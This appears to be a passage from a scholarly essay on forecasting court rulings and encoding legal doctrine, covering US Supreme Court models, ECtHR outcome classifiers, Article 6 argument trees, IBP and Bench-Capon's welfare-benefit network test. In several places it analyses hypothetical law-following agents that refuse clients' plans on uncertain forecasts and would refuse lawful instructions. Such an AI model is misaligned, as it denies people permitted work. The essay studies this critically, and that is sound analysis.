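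Even if the Court has agreed to hear the case, the best forecasts come late. Stiglitz's model makes its forecast when oral argument closes, usually years after the dispute began. An agent deciding at the start whether to act has no lower-court ruling, briefs or transcript. The model without argument data did no better than the baseline, even though it had the ruling and the briefs. None of these studies tested a forecast made only from the facts of a client's plan, which is what the agent would need.

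The forecast also covers the outcome, not the holding. In *NRC v. Texas*, from the 2024 Term, a lower court had struck down an action by the federal nuclear regulator. The Court reversed because the challenger had no right to judicial review under the relevant statute. A forecast of "reverse" would have been correct, but an agent could not have learned from it whether the regulator had acted lawfully. Martin and colleagues noticed this problem in 2004 and thought a model could in principle forecast the legal rule the Court would announce, if someone first devised a reliable way to code the legal arguments in hundreds of past cases. Language models may make that coding easier, but the scores in these studies still measure accuracy on votes and outcomes.

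A defender of prediction could answer that the argument from open texture is strongest for the Supreme Court, since Stiglitz accepts that the Court in a meaningful sense creates law when it decides cases.

The forecasts are rarely confident enough to act on. Stiglitz's forecasts for the 2024 Term fit a bell curve with an average of 65 percent for reversal and a standard deviation of 15 points. The stricter agent from the park example acts only if its chance of losing is below 20 percent. If its plan is lawful only when the Court reverses, it needs a forecast above 80 percent, which the curve gives for about one case in six. If its plan depends on an affirmance, it needs a forecast below 20 percent, which the curve almost never gives. The agent would refuse in nearly all of these cases, and it might have refused anyway on learning that the law was unsettled.

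A forecast based on the justices' political alignment also changes for reasons unrelated to the client's conduct. If a justice retires and a president of the other party names the successor, p for the drone flights could move from 40 to 60 percent overnight, even though the statute and precedents are the same. In Holmes's view, this would be a change in the law. If the agent told a company on Monday that its flights were lawful and on Tuesday that they were unlawful, the company would want to know which legal rule had changed, and the agent could only point to the appointment.

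Most questions an agent meets will never reach the Supreme Court, and they are probably easier to forecast. Stiglitz expects the Court's cases to be the least predictable in the legal system, since parties tend to settle the clear ones and the justices decline to hear most of the rest. He suggests next testing models on the federal appeals courts, which decide many more cases and have less freedom to depart from precedent. A forecaster might do very well there, but the constraint of precedent should help doctrinal reasoning too.

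Stiglitz proposes using predictability to measure how well an area of law guides people. His model correctly predicted 11 of 12 judicial power cases but only 6 of 10 criminal procedure cases, and he suggests that discretion may replace rules in criminal procedure. He acknowledges other explanations, such as that defendants facing prison may pursue weak claims that a company would settle.

His own figures show a further problem with treating a confident forecast as a sign of clear law. The model predicted 86 percent of votes correctly in cases that split 6–3, many of them along the usual ideological lines, but only 75 percent in unanimous cases. An agent that judged the law's clarity by how easily the votes could be forecast would have been more confident in the 6–3 cases, where the justices disagreed about what the law required, than in the unanimous ones.

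## Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

Researchers who forecast US Supreme Court rulings can use a database in which legal experts have coded every case by hand. Few European courts have anything similar, but the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg publishes the full text of its judgments online, and since 2016 researchers have trained models on that text. Because the court that decides a case also writes the judgment, the reported accuracy depends heavily on which part of which document a model is given.

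### How a complaint becomes a judgment

The court hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that now binds 46 countries. Nearly all complaints come from individuals. A prisoner might complain that his cell is so cramped that keeping him there is degrading treatment, which Article 3 of the Convention forbids. He must take the complaint through his own country's courts before applying to the court in Strasbourg. There, a single judge, a committee of three or a chamber of seven may declare his application inadmissible, for example because he sent it too late.

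Most applications fail before the court considers their merits. In 2015, according to *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016), single judges turned away about 78,700 applications, committees about 4,100 and chambers 900. The court delivered 891 judgments on the merits, which decide whether the state broke the Convention.

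If the prisoner's application survives the first check, the court may "communicate" it to his government by sending a summary of the facts as he describes them, with questions to answer. In a 2014 case against Hungary, for instance, the court asked about "inhuman or degrading treatment on account of their cramped prison conditions". The court communicates roughly 15 to 20 percent of applications, often years before it rules, according to *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, a 2021 workshop paper by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues.

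A chamber then usually decides the case by majority vote. A few cases go on to the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges whose decisions are final. The table lists the documents a model could use. All but the first are parts of the published judgment.

| Text | What it contains | When the court finishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Communicated case | The applicant's account of events, and questions to the government | Often years before the ruling |
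| Procedure | Who complained about which state, and how the case moved through the court | With the judgment |
| Facts: circumstances | The events behind the complaint and what the national courts did | With the judgment |
| Facts: relevant law | National law and other treaties | With the judgment |
| Law | The parties' arguments and the court's reasons | With the judgment |
| Operative provisions | The ruling: violation or no violation | With the judgment |

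### Word patterns and topics

Aletras and colleagues worked with judgments on Article 3, Article 6 (the right to a fair trial) and Article 8 (respect for private and family life, home and correspondence). This left 250, 80 and 254 cases after they kept equal numbers of violations and non-violations for each article, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers deleted the operative provisions, so that the ruling would not be in the model's input, and counted how often each judgment used the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words. They also grouped sequences that tended to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics". A support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the best dividing line between two classes, then gave each sequence or topic a weight, positive if it counted toward a violation and negative if it counted against one. They trained on nine tenths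 of the cases, tested on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every case.

Combining the circumstances section with the topics worked best, classifying 79 percent of cases correctly on average. The circumstances section alone reached 76 percent and the Law section only 62. Some topics corresponded to known lines of case law. For example, long prison sentences usually do not violate Article 3, while a state's failure to enforce its own courts' judgments often violates Article 6. Other topics are harder to interpret. The most frequent words in one topic associated with violations of Article 6 include "court", "applicant", "January" and "represented".

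Aletras and colleagues found that the facts section of a judgment predicted the outcome better than the law section did. They treat this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges in hard cases respond mainly to the facts and much less to legal rules. This inference is weak because, within a single article of the Convention, the legal rule stays nearly the same from case to case while the facts vary. Even if every judge applied Article 3 perfectly, outcomes would vary with the facts, and a classifier would still do best on the section that describes them. Aletras and colleagues accept that a sophisticated opponent of realism could explain their results.

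The Law section also did badly because many cases did not have one. The researchers count 162, 52 and 146 such cases for the three articles. They say the court had found these complaints inadmissible, and they scored the cases as "no violation". But the balanced sets contain only 125, 40 and 127 non-violations, so the counts probably come from the larger pool the researchers started with.

### Facts that the court wrote afterward

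Aletras and colleagues present their work as a step toward forecasting, but it is outcome classification, because the text and the ruling come from the same document. They acknowledge that they had no access to applications or briefs and used the published judgments as a stand-in, assuming that the two kinds of text are similar enough. They also concede that the court might word the facts to suit the outcome it prefers.

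They give three reasons to think the problem is small: the court mostly takes the facts from national courts, it has to look impartial, and the parties seldom dispute its summary. These are reasonable answers to a charge of bias, but an unbiased summary can still reveal the outcome. Suppose the prisoner complains about the size of his cell, the food and the opening of his letters, and the judges find a violation because of the cell. A careful clerk would give the cell's measurements in detail and mention the food in one line. A model could learn that detailed measurements are associated with violations, but that pattern would not help with an application that no judge has considered yet.

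Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff draft the facts section while the case is under way and do not finalize it until the court has decided. Masha Medvedeva's group at the University of Groningen argued in 2020 that the facts did not change after the court communicated the case. By 2021 the group had changed its mind. It described its earlier model as classification and reserved "forecasting" for predictions from text that existed before the decision.

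Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, sort the research into three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the ruling in the full text of a judgment that states it. Outcome categorization means sorting judgments by result after removing the ruling from the text, as Aletras and colleagues did. Outcome forecasting means predicting the result from material that predates the judgment. All three can achieve high accuracy, but only forecasting predicts how a pending case will end. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and found that only about 7 percent predicted court decisions.

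### Later cases and judges' surnames

The Groningen group's 2020 model used the same kind of algorithm on many more cases and covered nine articles of the Convention. The group removed the Law section along with the ruling, because the court's reasons often mention the result. The model classified 75 percent of cases correctly on average. On the three articles that Aletras and colleagues had studied, it reached 77 percent with 1,942 cases, while their model had reached 79 percent with 584 cases.

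These scores come from a random division of the cases, so a model could train on a judgment from 2016 and be tested on one from 2009. When the group trained on older judgments and tested on later ones, average accuracy on Articles 3, 6 and 8 fell to between 58 and 68 percent, and was lower when the gap was longer. The smaller training set does not explain most of the drop, since the model did almost as well when trained on a random sample of the same reduced size. The group suggests that the law and the problems people bring to court had changed. For instance, most private correspondence was by letter or telephone when the older Article 8 cases arose.

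In another experiment the group gave the model only the surnames of the judges on the bench, and it was right about 65 percent of the time on average. The group concluded that the judges on a chamber influence its decisions to a large extent. But the surnames also show which country the complaint is against and roughly when the court heard it, because the judge from the accused state always sits on the case and each state has only one judge at a time. The country and the date could each be related to the outcome. One Polish judge sat on chambers that found a violation of Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, in 6 cases and no violation in 38. On Article 14, which prohibits discrimination, his chambers found 34 violations and 36 non-violations, but neither set of figures shows how he voted.

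### A docket full of violations

The balanced data sets don't reflect how often the court finds a violation once it reaches a judgment. O'Sullivan and Beel (2019), in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, trained models for 12 articles on balanced data but tested them on judgments with outcomes in realistic proportions. The models were right on 68.8 percent of the test cases, while a rule that always predicted the most common past outcome for each article was right on 86.7 percent, or 1,262 of 1,456 cases.

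The Groningen group's model for Article 6 recognized 346 of 458 violations and 397 of 458 non-violations, so it was right 81 percent of the time on balanced data. Suppose it performed equally well on 1,000 new judgments, 900 of which find a violation, which is close to the real rate for Article 6. It would recognize about 680 of the violations and 87 of the 100 non-violations. Its accuracy would be 77 percent, while always predicting a violation would score 90 percent. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because balanced training keeps it from learning that violations are common, but it shows what a published accuracy figure would mean in use.

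The model would also be much less reliable when it predicted no violation. Its predictions of a violation would be right 98 percent of the time, but only 87 of its about 307 predictions of no violation, or 28 percent, would be right. A government agency that relied on one of these to go ahead with a plan would lose about seven times in ten if the case reached judgment. An engineer could adjust the model to predict violations more readily, but it would then behave more like the simple rule.

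### Forecasts from pending cases

The Groningen group turned to communicated cases to forecast in the strict sense. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the group's website, which downloaded new documents each month, trained a model on everything except the latest month and predicted that month's decisions. The site also highlighted the sentences that contributed most to each prediction. The 2020 paper reports 75 percent accuracy, and the group's 2021 paper reports around 70 percent.

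Neither figure is comparable with the 86.7 percent that O'Sullivan and Beel's simple rule achieved, because the decisions here include complaints that the court communicated and later found inadmissible. The system counts those complaints as non-violations, so violations make up a smaller share of these decisions than of judgments.

The 2021 paper compares classification and forecasting on a single set of cases. Medvedeva and colleagues gave the same kinds of model either the facts section of the final judgment or the earlier communicated text, and found that forecasting was much harder. One possible reason is that the final text reflects the outcome. Another is that it is more informative, because by then the government has given its side. The comparison does not separate these explanations, but a forecaster has neither advantage.

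Medvedeva and colleagues cite an American study with a similar result, in which Karl Branting and co-authors tried to predict whether a bar association would investigate a complaint about a lawyer. The study measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and is 1 for a perfect model. A model using only the text of the complaint scored 0.52. Adding other details, such as the lawyer's history, raised the score to 0.55. Adding the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70, so the larger gain came from judgments that people at the institution had already made.

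Communicated cases also have some of this character. The court chooses which complaints to communicate, and its questions often reveal how it classifies them legally. A model that predicts from the Hungarian document can use the court's view that the case is about cell size and Article 3, while an agent that advises a prison service before anyone has complained has only the floor plan. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, points out that the system's predictions use only part of what the judges considered, and adds that relying on them may lead lawyers to build a case on factors other than its legal merits.

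### Three attempts at repair

Santosh and colleagues wanted their models to rely on what a lawyer would consider relevant. They trained neural networks on about 11,000 cases and found several shortcuts. In one widely used data set, 2,600 of the roughly 7,000 training cases were inadmissible complaints that counted as non-violations. Their facts sections almost always open with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, while admissible cases put that information under Procedure. The word "represented" was therefore a strong clue to the outcome. Paragraph numbers were another, because they are lower in inadmissible cases, which have no Procedure section before the facts. A model could use either clue to identify thousands of non-violations without any information about human rights.

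Santosh and colleagues first trained small decision trees to predict the outcome from single words, removed the most predictive words, and trained new trees to find the next ones. An expert on the court then marked which words had no legal bearing. Finally, they used adversarial training, in which the main network learns to predict the ruling while a second network is trained to recover a spurious feature, such as the country or the length of the text, from the main network's internal representation of the case. The main network is also trained to make the second one fail. They report that the passages behind the corrected model's predictions matched the passages an expert had marked more closely than those of a model trained only to predict.

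This result is about agreement with experts, which can improve without the predictions becoming more accurate. Holmes's client might even object to removing the respondent state from the model's inputs. If the court finds against some governments far more often than others, he would want to know that, whatever the reason. A law-following agent has a better reason to leave the country out, since the Convention sets the same standard for every state.

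A second line of work has the model identify the facts that support its answer. For example, a sentence about police beating the applicant after his arrest suggests Article 3, while one about his year of birth supports nothing. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) built a network that selects paragraphs of the facts and bases its prediction only on those. The training penalizes it for selecting too many paragraphs and for leaving out paragraphs that would have been enough for the prediction on their own. The researchers compared the selections with paragraphs the court cited in its reasons and, for 50 cases, with paragraphs a legal expert chose. They describe the task as very challenging.

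The model predicts which articles the applicant says the state violated, not how the court will rule. Chalkidis and colleagues chose this easier task because a ruling depends heavily on earlier cases, which the facts of a new case do not include. The paragraphs the model selects show a reader which facts it used, but not the legal rule that makes them matter.

The third repair gives the model earlier cases. In *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues (2024) trained one network to find past cases whose applicants had made similar allegations, and another to combine the outcomes of those cases with the facts of the new one. They trained on cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested on cases from 2017 to 2019. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average F1 score for predicting which articles the court found violated rose from 64.2 to 69.1. On a harder version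 of the task, where the model must separate real violations from allegations that the court rejected, it rose from 62.0 to 67.8. Scores rose most for articles with few past cases.

The gain is real but modest, and the researchers acknowledge that they classified cases retrospectively. They also give the model only the facts and outcome of each earlier case, so it has to infer the holding without the court's reasons, like the boy in Hart's example of the hat in church.

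### Labels that could have been different

All these models treat the recorded ruling as the correct answer. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, argue that for many cases the data cannot supply one. Their term, label indeterminacy, comes from research on medical prediction. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered, so "died" is a doubtful label for training a model to predict recovery. Court records have similar gaps. Nobody learns how the judge would have ruled in a case that settled, or what a higher court would have decided if the loser had appealed.

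The outcome of *Muršić v. Croatia* depended on a procedural step. A prisoner complained about cramped cells, and in 2015 a chamber found no violation of Article 3. He asked for the case to be referred to the Grand Chamber, which ruled in 2016 that keeping him for 27 consecutive days in less than three square meters of personal space had violated the article. Without that request, the case would appear in a data set as a non-violation.

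Steging and Zbiegień tested how much the choice of labels affects a model. They used 5,902 chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases on Article 6, training on those from before 2015 and testing on the rest. They treated Grand Chamber rulings as correct and chamber rulings as uncertain, and labeled the chamber cases in nine ways. The table shows how each method would label a case in which the chamber voted five to two for a violation. The scores are correlations between predictions and rulings, with 100 being perfect and 0 no better than chance.

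| Treatment of chamber cases | Label after a 5–2 vote for a violation | Score on 34 Grand Chamber cases | Score on 871 chamber cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the chamber's ruling | Violation | −5 | 14 |
| Leave chamber cases out | None | 19 | 0 |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | None | 23 | 1 |
| Copy the ruling of the most similar Grand Chamber case | Depends on that case | 5 | 9 |
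| Enter the case once for each judge | Five entries for a violation, two against | −6 | 16 |
| Average the votes | 0.71 | 2 | 14 |
| Violation if any judge found one | Violation | 1 | 12 |
| No violation if any judge found none | No violation | 4 | 14 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | None | 1 | 15 |

The usual method in this field, keeping the chamber's ruling, did no better than chance on Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases did better on those cases but had almost no success with chamber cases. The ranking is unreliable because there are only 34 Grand Chamber test cases and the scores varied greatly between training sets.

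The effect on single cases was large. For one ordinary chamber case, the average predicted chance of a violation was 0.93 when one judge's vote for a violation was enough to count as one, and 0.02 when the researchers kept only unanimous cases. An agent that refuses to act when it is more likely than not to lose would refuse under the first method and go ahead under the second. Steging and Zbiegień looked for an explanation in the case itself and found none. The difference is partly due to the weakness of the models, and a better model might vary less. The researchers chose the case to illustrate the problem and do not claim that any of the nine methods is correct.

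Label indeterminacy is different from legal uncertainty. When parties settle a case that any lawyer could have decided, the label is missing even though the law is clear. The Grand Chamber may also decide a case by nine votes to eight, which gives a definite label to a question that divided the judges.

### What "predicted ruling" means for this court

Suppose a prison service asks its AI agent whether it may put three men in a cell of a certain size, and the agent refuses anything the court would probably condemn. The agent could estimate that probability from the share of complaints that end in a judgment against the state. In 2015 this was about 1 percent at most, since the court rejected some 83,700 applications and delivered 891 judgments. The agent could instead use the share of judgments that find a violation, which was about 87 percent in O'Sullivan and Beel's test cases. The first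 figure mostly measures how few complaints get past the court's screening. The second, like the Supreme Court's reversal rate in the drone example, covers only cases that have already been screened.

The predicted-ruling rule requires p, the chance of losing if the court heard a case about this cell, and neither figure measures that. No data set can contain the answer for a plan that nobody has carried out, so a model can only extrapolate from cases that applicants chose to bring and the court chose to hear.

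The agent must also decide which judges to predict. In the Article 6 test cases, chambers found a violation 70 percent of the time and the Grand Chamber 47 percent. A defender of prediction can reasonably pick the chamber, since its ruling binds the state unless the Grand Chamber replaces it, and the Grand Chamber had decided only about 3 percent of the Article 6 cases in the data. That choice settles how to label a decided case. But a prison service relying on a correct forecast of the chamber's 2015 ruling on Mr. Muršić's cell would have concluded that the cell was lawful, and the Grand Chamber held the following year that it was not.

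In 2016 the Grand Chamber set out a strong presumption that giving prisoners less than three square meters each in a shared cell violates Article 3. An agent can apply that presumption to a floor plan, so it hardly needs a statistical forecast for such a cell. Before 2016 the court's decisions were inconsistent about how much weight the figure carried, so an agent reasoning from precedent would also have been unsure.

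## A model of the right to a fair trial built from doctrine

The classifiers that researchers trained on Strasbourg judgments contain no statement of the law. In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) instead wrote out the European Convention on Human Rights' conditions for a fair trial as a logical structure and ran 40 decided cases through it. The program reached the court's result in 39 of them and printed its steps for each case.

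### From the Convention to 35 questions

Article 6 entitles people to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial court. Courts must also presume a defendant innocent and respect a list of minimum rights, including the right to a lawyer and, where necessary, an interpreter. The text doesn't specify how long is reasonable or when a judge counts as impartial, so lawyers look to the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Collenette and colleagues used the guides to this case law that the Court publishes for lawyers, so they didn't have to analyze hundreds of judgments one by one.

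The model is a tree with the verdict at the top. The verdict depends on five issues, and most of these depend on factors, the field's term for typical patterns of fact that favor one side. The bottom level consists of 35 yes-or-no questions that a lawyer who knows the case and the Convention should be able to answer with confidence.

| Issue | What must hold | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is a victim | A single answer | 1 |
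| The application is admissible | A well-founded complaint about something fundamental, after the national courts have dealt with it | 3 |
| The proceedings were fair and public | Reasonable time, impartiality, publicity, equality between the parties, access to a court, legal certainty | 16 |
| The applicant was presumed innocent | Presumption of innocence, burden of proof on the prosecution, benefit of the doubt | 3 |
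| The applicant had the minimum rights | Prompt information, time to prepare, a chance to defend oneself, legal assistance, examination of witnesses, an interpreter | 12 |

Every node above the questions has an acceptance condition, a rule that determines whether the node holds based only on the nodes directly below it. If a node s has children c₁ to cₙ, its value is v(s) = Cₛ(v(c₁), …, v(cₙ)), where Cₛ is the node's acceptance condition. Logicians call this kind of structure an abstract dialectical framework. The condition at the top requires all five issues to hold, in which case the state has not violated Article 6. Conditions lower down can also contain "or" and "not". For example, legal certainty fails if the national courts have been deeply divided for a long time and nobody has used the available means to resolve the conflict.

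A person answers the questions. The program, written in the logic language Prolog, works up the tree from the answers and prints a sentence about each node, ending with the verdict.

### One case, with one answer changed

In *Marguš v. Croatia* the court found no violation of Article 6. The researchers entered 30 of the 35 factors as present. The other five cover circumstances such as an attempt to escape trial or a reopened case, and aren't needed for a finding of "no violation". If the authorities had kept the applicant from seeing a lawyer, only one factor, f40 in the program, would drop out of the list.

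| Node | *Marguš* as entered | Without f40 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | holds | holds |
| Admissible | holds | holds |
| Fair and public | holds | holds |
| Presumed innocent | holds | holds |
| Chance to defend oneself | holds | **fails** |
| Legal assistance | holds | holds |
| Minimum rights | holds | **fails** |
| Verdict | no violation | **violation** |

The node for defending oneself requires f40, so it fails. The minimum-rights issue then fails too, because it requires all six of its parts. The verdict requires all five issues, so the government loses. The government could see from the printed steps which finding decided the case, and could then contest that finding or argue that the condition misstates the law.

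The second argument would be a good one here. In *Ibrahim and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2016), the Grand Chamber held that questioning suspects before they can see a lawyer does not automatically make their trial unfair, and that judges must look at the proceedings as a whole. A chain of necessary conditions cannot express that kind of overall assessment. The framework does allow conditions that weigh factors against each other, but the Article 6 tree has none. Adding the question "Were the proceedings fair overall?" would only leave the verdict to the person answering.

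### Who supplied the answers

The program correctly decided all ten test cases from the evaluation of a 2020 version of the model and 29 of 30 new ones. Half of the new cases were violations. *Khanustaranov v. Russia* is in both batches, so the program got 38 of 39 different cases right. The accuracy is about 97 percent whether that case is counted once or twice, and guessing would have been right about half the time.

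The researchers assigned the factors themselves, using the finished judgments. This is outcome classification, as it was for the text classifiers, and here the inputs reveal even more of the outcome. One of the 35 questions is whether the national courts dealt with the case in a reasonable time. In many Article 6 cases that is the whole dispute, and once the judges have written that eight years was too long, little reasoning is left before the verdict. The 97 percent is good evidence that the upper part of the tree combines findings as the court does. The test doesn't measure how often a lawyer with only the case file would answer the questions as the court later did. Collenette and colleagues compare their figure with the 84 percent that an earlier classifier achieved on Article 6, but that program had to work from raw text.

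Even the finished judgment may not include all the reasoning behind the decision. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that judges often deliberately leave some of it out.

The one error was in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*. The researchers had marked factor f10 as present when it was absent, and with f10 removed the program finds the violation. They traced the mistake to that one entry, which nobody could do with a set of word weights. The wording of f10 may have contributed to the mistake. It is phrased as whether the government caused any unreasonable delays, but the tree needs f10 for a finding of *no* violation, so marking it present has to mean that the government caused none.

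### Predicting by way of issues

Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), an older program from the same field, was designed to predict the outcomes of American trade-secret disputes, in which one company accuses another of taking confidential information. Kevin Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus published it in 2003. *Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, an introduction to a later open-source version, compares the program's method to the way an expert lawyer reasons by analogy with earlier cases.

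IBP starts from a logical model of a trade secret claim. To win, the owner of the information must show that it was a trade secret and that the defendant either obtained it by improper means or broke a confidence by using or disclosing it. IBP sorts the factors of a new case by issue. If all the factors on an issue favor one side, that side wins the issue. If they conflict, the program looks for past cases with the same conflict.

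Suppose an owner kept a recipe under lock and key but showed it to an outside supplier. If owners won every past case with those two factors, IBP predicts that this owner will win the issue. If they won most of them, it tries to explain the exceptions, for instance by finding that an owner who lost had also published the recipe. If it finds no explanation, it abstains on that issue. It then combines its results on the issues to predict who wins the case.

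Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on fewer than 200 decided cases, predicting each one from the others. IBP was right about 92 percent of the time, more often than the standard machine-learning algorithms they tried on the same data. Here too, people had assigned the factors. The two researchers later added a program to assign factors from a written description of the case, but it did this much less well than IBP predicted outcomes.

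IBP predicts a case's outcome from the record of who won earlier cases, as Holmes's lawyer would, and a judge could write down the reasoning it follows. Courts rank factors much as IBP does. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), an Alabama court noted that courts had protected information as a trade secret even when competitors could easily have duplicated it. Collenette and colleagues read the decision as putting the owner's security measures ahead of the ease of copying.

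So one procedure can both predict rulings and apply doctrine, at least where courts decide for reasons that the factors describe. IBP would still learn from a run of badly decided cases. If judges in some county always sided with the local employer, the employer would win there even with weak claims, and the program would count those wins as precedents. The Article 6 tree would not have this bias, because its conditions come from guides to the law and were not fitted to results.

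### The price of writing the law down

Someone has to build each tree by hand with a legal expert, and the tree works only for the question it was built for. Ludi van Leeuwen, Tadeusz Zbiegień and Cor Steging built such trees for articles of the Japanese Civil Code and describe the difficulties in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025). Their tree for Article 593 determines whether a contract to lend something free of charge is effective. It was not enough to answer a bar exam question about the same article, because the answer also depended on other articles. In that question, the owner of a building lends it to one person, then makes a loan contract with another and transfers the building, and the first borrower wants damages.

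A written condition can be wrong, too. Article 6 lets a court exclude the public for good reasons, such as the interests of a child, but requires judgment to be pronounced publicly. In the Article 6 tree printed by Collenette and colleagues, the publicity condition holds if there was no reason to exclude the public and both the hearing and the judgment were public, or if there was a reason and neither was public. A court that closed the hearing to protect a child and then read its judgment aloud in public would not meet the condition, and the tree would report a violation. The mistake may exist only in the printed table, and it caused no error in the 40 tests. Anyone who compares the condition with the article can find the mistake and correct it without changing the other nodes.

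The law also changes after the model is finished. Collenette and colleagues built a second tree for admissibility, the stage at which most applications fail, and a website that guides users through its questions. Fourteen lawyers who work with the court tried it. Most thought it would save them time, though one asked for references to the leading cases, which the explanations lacked. Three of its questions refer to a six-month time limit, but for final decisions since February 2022 applicants have had only four months. An agent relying on the tree would wrongly tell a client in the fifth month after such a decision that she could still apply.

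Collenette and colleagues argue that such changes are easier to make in a tree than in a trained classifier, which needs new decisions to learn from. This seems right for a deadline, which an engineer can correct quickly once someone notices the change. It is less clear for a change like the one in *Ibrahim*, where the lawyers would first have to agree on what the new condition is.

### Language models as builders and readers

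Language models could take over writing the conditions or answering the questions. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested the first with an invented article, adapted from the Polish Criminal Code, that punishes anyone who drives "under the influence of alcohol or intoxicating substances and poses a threat". On one reading, the threat requirement applies only to users of other substances, so driving under the influence of alcohol is enough. On the other, it applies to everyone. ChatGPT built a tree for the second reading in all ten runs, and further prompting did not produce the first. This consistency is a problem because someone who saw only the finished tree would not know that the article was ambiguous. An agent using the tree would treat a drunk driver on an empty road as acting lawfully.

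Other researchers have used models to identify which legal elements or factors are present in a case. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on human-annotated cases to assign the elements of an Article 6 tree. In another paper from the NLL2FR workshop, Wachara Fungwacharakorn, May Myo Zin and Ken Satoh tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on eight trade-secret factors. Each model wrote 254 short case descriptions, one for nearly every combination of the factors, and both models then identified the factors present. They did well on concrete events, such as hiring away a competitor's key staff, and worst on whether the owner had disclosed the information to outsiders or in public. Some of the mistakes may come from the descriptions, which were also written by a language model.

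*Whose Alignment?* (2026) used 1,000 real Article 6 decisions, half of which found violations. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no features, and a simple statistical model then assigned each feature a weight. Given one violation and one non-violation, the model ranked the violation higher 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Coding errors may explain part of the gap between this and the 97 percent for hand-assigned factors, but the features also differ, and a weighted sum is cruder than a tree.

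Some evidence suggests that language models represent the relevant distinctions internally. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, found that a simple classifier could identify all 26 standard trade-secret factors from the internal activations of three small open models. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did nearly as well on the same passages, so the result doesn't show whether the models represent the legal concepts or only the words that usually accompany them. The passages were also artificial, each two to four sentences long and written to express one factor.

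A tree like the one for Article 6 needs very accurate answers. In *Marguš*, reversing any one of the 30 factors the researchers marked as present would change the result. If a reader gets each answer right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all 30 will be right only about 55 percent of the time (0.98³⁰). Errors matter less in cases with a real violation, because an error elsewhere in the tree leaves the result unchanged. Even a reader this accurate would therefore report many violations that did not happen, and an agent that obeyed the tree would refuse lawful instructions. Engineers could rerun the tree with each doubtful answer reversed and send the case to a lawyer whenever the result changes, but because so many answers are decisive, the lawyer would see almost every case in which the agent had a doubt.

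## A welfare-benefit test of right answers and wrong reasons

A lawyer can check the Article 6 tree one condition at a time, but a trained neural network contains no list of conditions to check. *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) tests whether a network that gives the right answers has also learned the right rule. Bench-Capon invented a law, so he knew the correct answer to every case and the reason for it.

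### Six conditions for a hospital visit

The law pays a benefit to pensioners to cover the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

1. The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
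4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

The conditions on age and distance are the hardest to learn, because in each the effect of one fact depends on another. Sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65, and living 30 miles away counts for or against an applicant depending on the type of patient.

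Bench-Capon wrote a program that generated 2,400 applicants, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Half of them qualified. The program divided the rest into groups of 200, made each group fail a different condition, and filled in the remaining facts at random, so most of these applicants failed other conditions too. He trained three neural networks of different depths on these cases and tested them on 2,000 new applicants. The networks classified between 98.75 and 99.25 percent of the new applicants correctly.

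He then generated applicants who met every condition except possibly the one on age, and varied their age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks approved men and women of almost any age. The third took some account of age, but it set the threshold far too low and put the difference between men and women at 15 years instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three on the ordinary test. All three networks ignored the condition on distance.

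### How a network can miss a condition and score 99 percent

An ineligible applicant with mostly random facts usually fails several conditions, and a network needs to detect only one of them to refuse correctly. Bench-Capon estimated the effect by assuming that random facts satisfy any given condition half the time. Suppose a network applies k of the six conditions perfectly and treats the others as met. It refuses all 200k applicants whom the program built to fail those k conditions. It also refuses any of the others who happen to fail one of the k, which is a share of 1 − (½)ᵏ. The number of correct refusals is therefore

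200k + 200(6 − k)(1 − (½)ᵏ).

With four conditions, the network correctly rejects 800 + 375, or 1,175, of the 1,200 ineligible applicants. It also approves all 1,200 eligible ones, so it is right in 2,375 of 2,400 cases. The last column below shows the same calculation for a harder test, in which every ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition.

| Conditions the network applies | Ineligible applicants approved, of 1,200 | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy when each ineligible applicant fails one condition |
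|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
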